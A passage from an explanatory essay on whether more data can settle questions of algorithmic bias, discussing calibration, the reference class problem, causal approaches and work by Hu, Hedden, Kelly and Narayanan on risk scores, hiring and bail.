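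The moral premise matters most for the recent models that favour Black candidates. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as unfair, because identical files should get identical decisions. Someone else might argue that a Black applicant with the same record has probably overcome more to achieve it and deserves a higher score. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly argue that if prosecutors can fairly allow for discriminatory policing when they read an arrest record, then charging white suspects more often than Black suspects with the same record isn't evidence of discrimination against white suspects. So even a correctly measured gap of three points in favour of Black names can't be classed as bias or ruled out as bias until someone decides what equal treatment requires.

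## Deciding whether more data would settle the question

Testing more résumés would show more precisely how much a model favours Black names, but not whether the preference is a bias. People disagree about how general this problem is. Some think bias is a definite fact that is hard to find, so larger and better datasets should eventually reveal it. Others think "biased" has no definite meaning until someone defines it, so an institution could collect records forever without getting an answer. An auditor needs to know which view is true of a particular question before paying for more data.

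### No two people are alike

The broadest argument that bias is not well defined has five steps:

1. A process is biased if otherwise identical members of two groups have different prospects.
2. Real people differ in endless ways, so no two of them are otherwise identical.
3. Every comparison therefore treats some different people as alike, and someone has to choose which traits to group them by.
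4. Different choices can give opposite answers, as they did for the farmer's sheep and goats.
5. Nothing in the records favours one choice over another, so there is no right answer.

One reply is that the problem is only a shortage of data. A lender's auditor has to decide whether income matters more than age because there are too few applicants to compare women and men who match on both. With enough applicants, every combination of income, age, job and town would include both women and men, and the auditor could compare them directly.

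However, the number of applicants needed grows very fast with the number of traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce about a million combinations, or cells, and 33 produce 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Some cells would never contain both groups, no matter how many people applied. For example, if the form asks where applicants studied, the cells for a women-only college will contain no men. The list of traits may also be endless, in which case any dataset leaves some out.

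These difficulties don't show that there is no right answer. An auditor can compare applicants who are similar but not identical. If approval rates change gradually with income, someone who earns $40,000 is a good match for someone who earns $40,200. The auditor can also ignore traits that have no bearing on the decision. Random assignment, as in the résumé tests, accounts for all the remaining traits at once, including those nobody has thought of. Step 5 therefore fails wherever such an experiment is possible.

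Filling every cell would show whether the lender treats women and men differently when everything else on file is the same, but it would not settle everything. If women did better in some cells and worse in others, the overall result would depend on how much weight each cell received, as it did for the Berkeley departments. Comparing within cells also holds mediators equal, so discrimination through a proxy such as career breaks would not show up in any cell.

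### What Emily's score means

It is also hard to say what one person's score means, because each person belongs to many groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that calibration within groups can't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone who receives it, a benefit its defenders often claim for it.

In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a risk score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows how many of them turn out to have the predicted outcome.

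| People who score 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. It isn't calibrated by sex, because men average 92.5% and women average 67.5%.

Emily is white, female and 20, and her score is 8. Judged as a white person or as a 20-year-old, she has an 80% chance of the outcome. Judged as a woman, she has a 67.5% chance, and as a white woman aged 20, a 70% chance. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. A person belongs to many groups, and these can suggest different probabilities. Data on a million more people in each group would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which one applies to Emily.

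Under Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, more data would keep changing the answer, because reliable statistics would become available for narrower and narrower classes. Using the most specific figure, 70%, seems sensible for similar reasons, but it could change in the same way. Suppose that half of the white women aged 20 who score 8 have jobs, and that the outcome occurs for 50% of those with jobs and 90% of those without. If Emily has a job, her figure falls to 50%, and her education or health might change it again.

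Hu adds that the usual argument for calibration would still fail even if the reference class problem were solved. Scores calibrated by race mean the same thing for everyone only if race is the right reference class for every person scored, which is very unlikely. Anyone with a general method for finding the right class could look up Emily's probability directly and would not need the assurance that the scores are calibrated.

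### Calibration in every group

Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, so an auditor who requires this to avoid choosing groups will reject every imperfect predictor. Hu points out that if a predictor makes any mistakes, one can put the people it was wrong about in their own group, where its scores will not be calibrated.

*Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) proves this result using groups of one person. If Emily is the only member of her group, the share of the group with the outcome is either 0% or 100%, and a calibrated score for her must equal that share. The same applies to everyone else. Even if scores may be off by up to 10 points in each group, everyone with the outcome must have a score of at least 90%, and everyone without it a score of at most 10%.

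The theorem is less damaging if outcomes involve real chance. One in six is the best forecast anyone can give for a fair die landing on six, yet it fails badly in the group of throws that landed on six. That group is unreasonable because it is defined by the outcome. In groups chosen beforehand, a score that gave each person their true chance would be right on average without being perfect. Nobody knows whether a defendant has a true chance of reoffending, meaning a probability that no further fact about them would change. The theorem shows that an imperfect score will always fail for some group, but that failure alone doesn't make the score unfair.

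Computer scientists have developed a less demanding approach, multicalibration, which calibrates scores within a large collection of overlapping groups. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the collection includes the right reference class for Emily.

Hu concludes that the problem affects every statistical criterion meant to show fairness to individuals. Equal error rates, for example, also describe groups, and Emily belongs to groups with different error rates. Hu allows that such criteria might have some other justification, or serve as a warning that something else is wrong. But an individual can't conclude from them that the algorithm has treated her fairly.

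### Fairness to groups instead of individuals

A defender of these criteria can answer that audits were only meant to compare groups. Hu's table shows that a score of 8 corresponds to different risks for women and men. If the percentages came from a small sample, more records would settle whether the risks really differ. A regulator deciding whether to demand a better algorithm may not need to know anything else.

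The drawback is that a group can show no disparity overall even while some of its members do badly. Hu discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's example of an insurer whose algorithm predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores alone. The four groups are equal in size.

| Drivers | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
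| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

On average, the predicted risk is 7.5% and the actual risk 3.75% for both young and old drivers. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. But old drivers with good credit get the same score as young drivers with good credit, even though they are a third less risky. Old drivers with bad credit get a better deal than they deserve, but that is little consolation to those with good credit. Young drivers can also complain, because bad credit doubles their predicted risk but is unrelated to their actual risk. This is another case of errors cancelling out, and an insurer that reported only the averages by age would hide them.

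An intermediate position is that the criteria protect individuals from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Hu replies that if a judge acts only on Emily's score, no statistic can show whether the judge treated her as a woman, as a white person or as a 20-year-old. Hu is right about statistics on scores and outcomes, but changing only the sex recorded on her file would provide some evidence of a different kind.

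### Causes as a guide to the right groups

A more promising reply is that causes determine how to divide people into groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that causal knowledge removes the reference class problem from causal explanations. To find out whether smoking causes heart disease, one should compare smokers and non-smokers who are alike in the other causes of heart disease, except any that smoking itself affects.

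In Cartwright's example, smokers exercise more than other people. Suppose that smoking raises the risk of heart disease from 10% to 15% for people who exercise and from 30% to 35% for people who don't. If 80% of smokers exercise, their overall risk is 19%. If only 20% of non-smokers exercise, their overall risk is 26%, and smoking appears to protect the heart. Dividing people by exercise corrects the mistake because exercise affects the disease. There would be no reason to divide them by shoe size or star sign. Pearl's back-door rule further shortens the list of factors to hold equal, since it requires only enough of them to block the spurious routes between smoking and the disease, not every cause of the disease.

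This is a strong answer to the argument from unique individuals, because the endless differences between people matter much less if only a few of them can distort the comparison. The analyst still has to know the causes, which records of who smoked and who fell ill don't show. According to the Encyclopedia, most philosophers now think that causation can't be defined by probabilities alone.

Causal knowledge also doesn't answer Emily's question, because a causal effect is usually an average over many people. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a treatment raises the risk of heart disease only for people who were born prematurely. If they are a tenth of the population and their risk rises by 10 points, the average effect is one point, although nobody's risk rises by that amount. Similarly, an auditor could know exactly how much a borrower's sex affects a bank's decisions without knowing the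 probability that Emily will repay her loan. A causal diagram also doesn't show whether fairness concerns the total effect of sex or only the direct effect, which was the dispute about Berkeley.

### Restricting the audit to important groups

Another way to shorten the list is to consider only socially salient groups, such as those defined by race and sex. Stewart objects that the groups that matter can change. The economist Amartya Sen gives two examples. People who wear size 8 shoes have little in common, but they would have more in common if a shortage made that size almost impossible to find. People born between nine and ten in the morning would become an important group if a superstitious ruler began to persecute them.

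Stewart also shows that calibration may be impossible for as few as two chosen groupings unless the predictions are perfect. Suppose a lender has three applicants: a Black man and a Black woman who will repay their loans, and a white man who won't. The lender can give both men a 50% chance of repaying and keep the scores calibrated by sex. But the Black man is the only Black applicant with a score of 50%, and he will repay, so the scores aren't calibrated by race.

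This obstacle arises here because each combination of race and sex contains only one person. With thousands of applicants, the lender could give each person the repayment rate for their combination, and the scores would be calibrated by race, by sex and by both, even though many predictions would be wrong. The same method would fix Hu's table. Its main drawback is that the lender would have to use race and sex to set the scores, which many people consider unfair and the law may forbid.

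A fixed list of groups therefore gives the auditor a question that more data can answer. Fixing the list doesn't show whether it is the right one, so the auditor still faces Kong's dilemma between subdividing groups endlessly and leaving some groups unprotected.

### People, coins and rooms

Hu mainly criticizes *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021), which defends calibration with an imaginary case. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, reports the chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

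| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| All wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores which room people are in, uses the only relevant fact about them, and makes the best possible predictions. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Yet it violates 10 of the 11 statistical criteria the paper lists, including equal error rates, even though half the people in each room get heads. The error rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict, and repeating the experiment with millions of coins in the same proportions would produce the same gaps. The algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden therefore concludes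 that none of the other 10 criteria is necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence of unfairness.

The paper acknowledges that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and the room doesn't affect the coin. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, presents a further objection from a paper written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. One can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times. Machine-learning systems predict what one person will do from data about many others. Hertweck and colleagues therefore hold that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most such systems, and that it remains an open question whether fairness requires any of the other criteria in those cases.

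Hertweck is right that Hedden's example depends mainly on the labels on the coins. A coin's label solves the reference class problem, because once one has read it, no fact about the person or the room changes the chance of heads, but people have no such label. Still, the objection doesn't show that any of the ten criteria is necessary. The blood test discussed earlier also had unequal error rates for two groups, and it made its predictions from other people's data, as medical tests do. Hedden's example is enough to show that unequal errors can arise without unfairness, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether they arose that way in a real court.

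### Bias as departure from a norm

Two analysts who agreed on the groups, the causes and every figure could still disagree about bias if they judged the figures by different standards. Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares a biased coin, which departs from the standard set by a fair one, with a biased referee, who departs from a norm of impartiality. Calling something biased is a criticism only in the referee's case.

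Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, apply a similar definition to algorithms, so that the same model can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their main example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. Suppose a model predicts good first-year grades for 70% of majority students and 50% of minority students, and the predictions come true. In the second year, once the minority students have overcome a harder start, 80% of each group get good grades. One analyst says the model is unbiased because its predictions were accurate, while another says it is biased because a university should care how students do once they have settled in. Both have read the records correctly, so grades from more students would not settle their disagreement.

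The standard also depends on how the university uses the model. Minority students lose places if it rejects applicants with low predictions, but they benefit if it uses the same predictions to offer tutoring. Fazelpour and Danks think disagreements about values are harder to resolve for algorithms than in politics, because people with different values can often support the same policy, while different goals almost always produce different models.

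Even a rule that is not based on data can be biased for one purpose and harmless for another. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how schools in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The schools were slow to hire enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson also supervised the last alphabetical section of a large mathematics exam, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The sorting was similar, but it harmed nobody there because the hall was as good as the others. Better data would not have helped the schoolchildren, because their names were already correct.

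Kelly describes the norms as objective, which makes it harder to call these questions indeterminate. If one of the university's analysts has the wrong norm, the question had an answer before anyone chose a standard. But the analysts would have to find that answer by moral argument, and more grades would not help. People who doubt that such norms are objective will say that the university has to choose a standard. On either view, the university should stop collecting grades and discuss what it wants the predictions for.

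Kelly also observes that people's views about a topic influence whom they consider biased about it. Someone who thinks a referee's decision was correct is less likely to suspect the referee, so two people who watch the same match can end up with different evidence of bias.

### Whether algorithmic fairness is the right question

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness belongs to a whole system of decision-making, including the institution and the people it affects, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error. Narayanan co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the experience an "exercise in disillusionment".

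Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts could still use its scores to jail people for what they might do, and many people object to that whatever the error rates. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

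Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a program that scored candidates at random would pass too. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product can predict job performance. Journalists found that adding a bookshelf to the background of a video interview greatly raised the candidate's score in one program. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people. An audit that compares applicants for one job can't detect this, because applicants for better-paid jobs never take the test.

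The effect of a score also depends on the people who use it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, release rates within each county rose by similar amounts for white and Black defendants. But judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, so white defendants benefited more across the state. An audit of the algorithm's error rates would not have revealed this, because the difference came from the judges and from where people lived.

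Narayanan considers some of the remaining questions political. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and journalists found that the share of Black residents living in those areas was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the choice was unjust because it perpetuated older inequalities, but he thinks the public has to decide how far a company must make up for a country's history. Officials also cannot simply state their values in advance and leave the rest to an algorithm. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people discover how they rank values such as freedom and security only by choosing between actual policies.

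Narayanan is right that an audit of scores leaves out much of what can harm people. But studying the whole system still requires comparisons between groups. The Kentucky finding, for example, depended on dividing the defendants by county. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can help with diagnosis, and credits the pressure for fairer algorithms with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased by gender.

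According to the essay, more data also may not be worth their cost, because gathering data and building models takes money that an agency could spend on the people it serves. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most.

### What unlimited records would leave undecided

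Suppose an analyst could get records for any number of defendants from a court that uses risk scores to decide who gets bail. The records include each defendant's traits, score, bail decision and later conduct, but the analyst can't run experiments. The views in this dispute imply different limits on what the analyst could determine from the records.

| View | What the analyst still couldn't decide |
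|---|---|
| No two people are alike | Whether the court is biased |
| Enough data would fill every cell | Only how the court treats people in cells that never contain both groups |
| Hu | Which group's rate gives the risk of a particular defendant |
| Causes determine the right division | Which traits are confounders and which are mediators, if the causes are unknown |
| Only important groups matter | Which groups are important |
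| Hedden | Whether the algorithm meets conditions on its inner workings, such as not using proxies for race |
| Kelly; Fazelpour and Danks | Which norm the court ought to meet |
| Narayanan | Whether the court should jail people because of a prediction |

Only the views in the first two rows clearly conflict, and both are overstated. Although no two defendants are alike, the records would show whether women with a score of 8 reoffend less often than men with the same score. But even if every cell were full, they would not show whether race affected bail through poverty or only appeared to. The other views mostly concern different questions, so several of them can be right about the same court.

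To test whether more data would help, an auditor can imagine two competent analysts who both have these unlimited records. If the analysts would have to agree, as they would about the women and men who score 8, collecting more cases would help. If one could think that neighbourhood is a confounder and the other that it is a mediator, the court needs evidence about causes, such as how defendants came to live where they do. If they could disagree because one thinks a prediction is never a good enough reason to jail someone, more records of any kind would not help.
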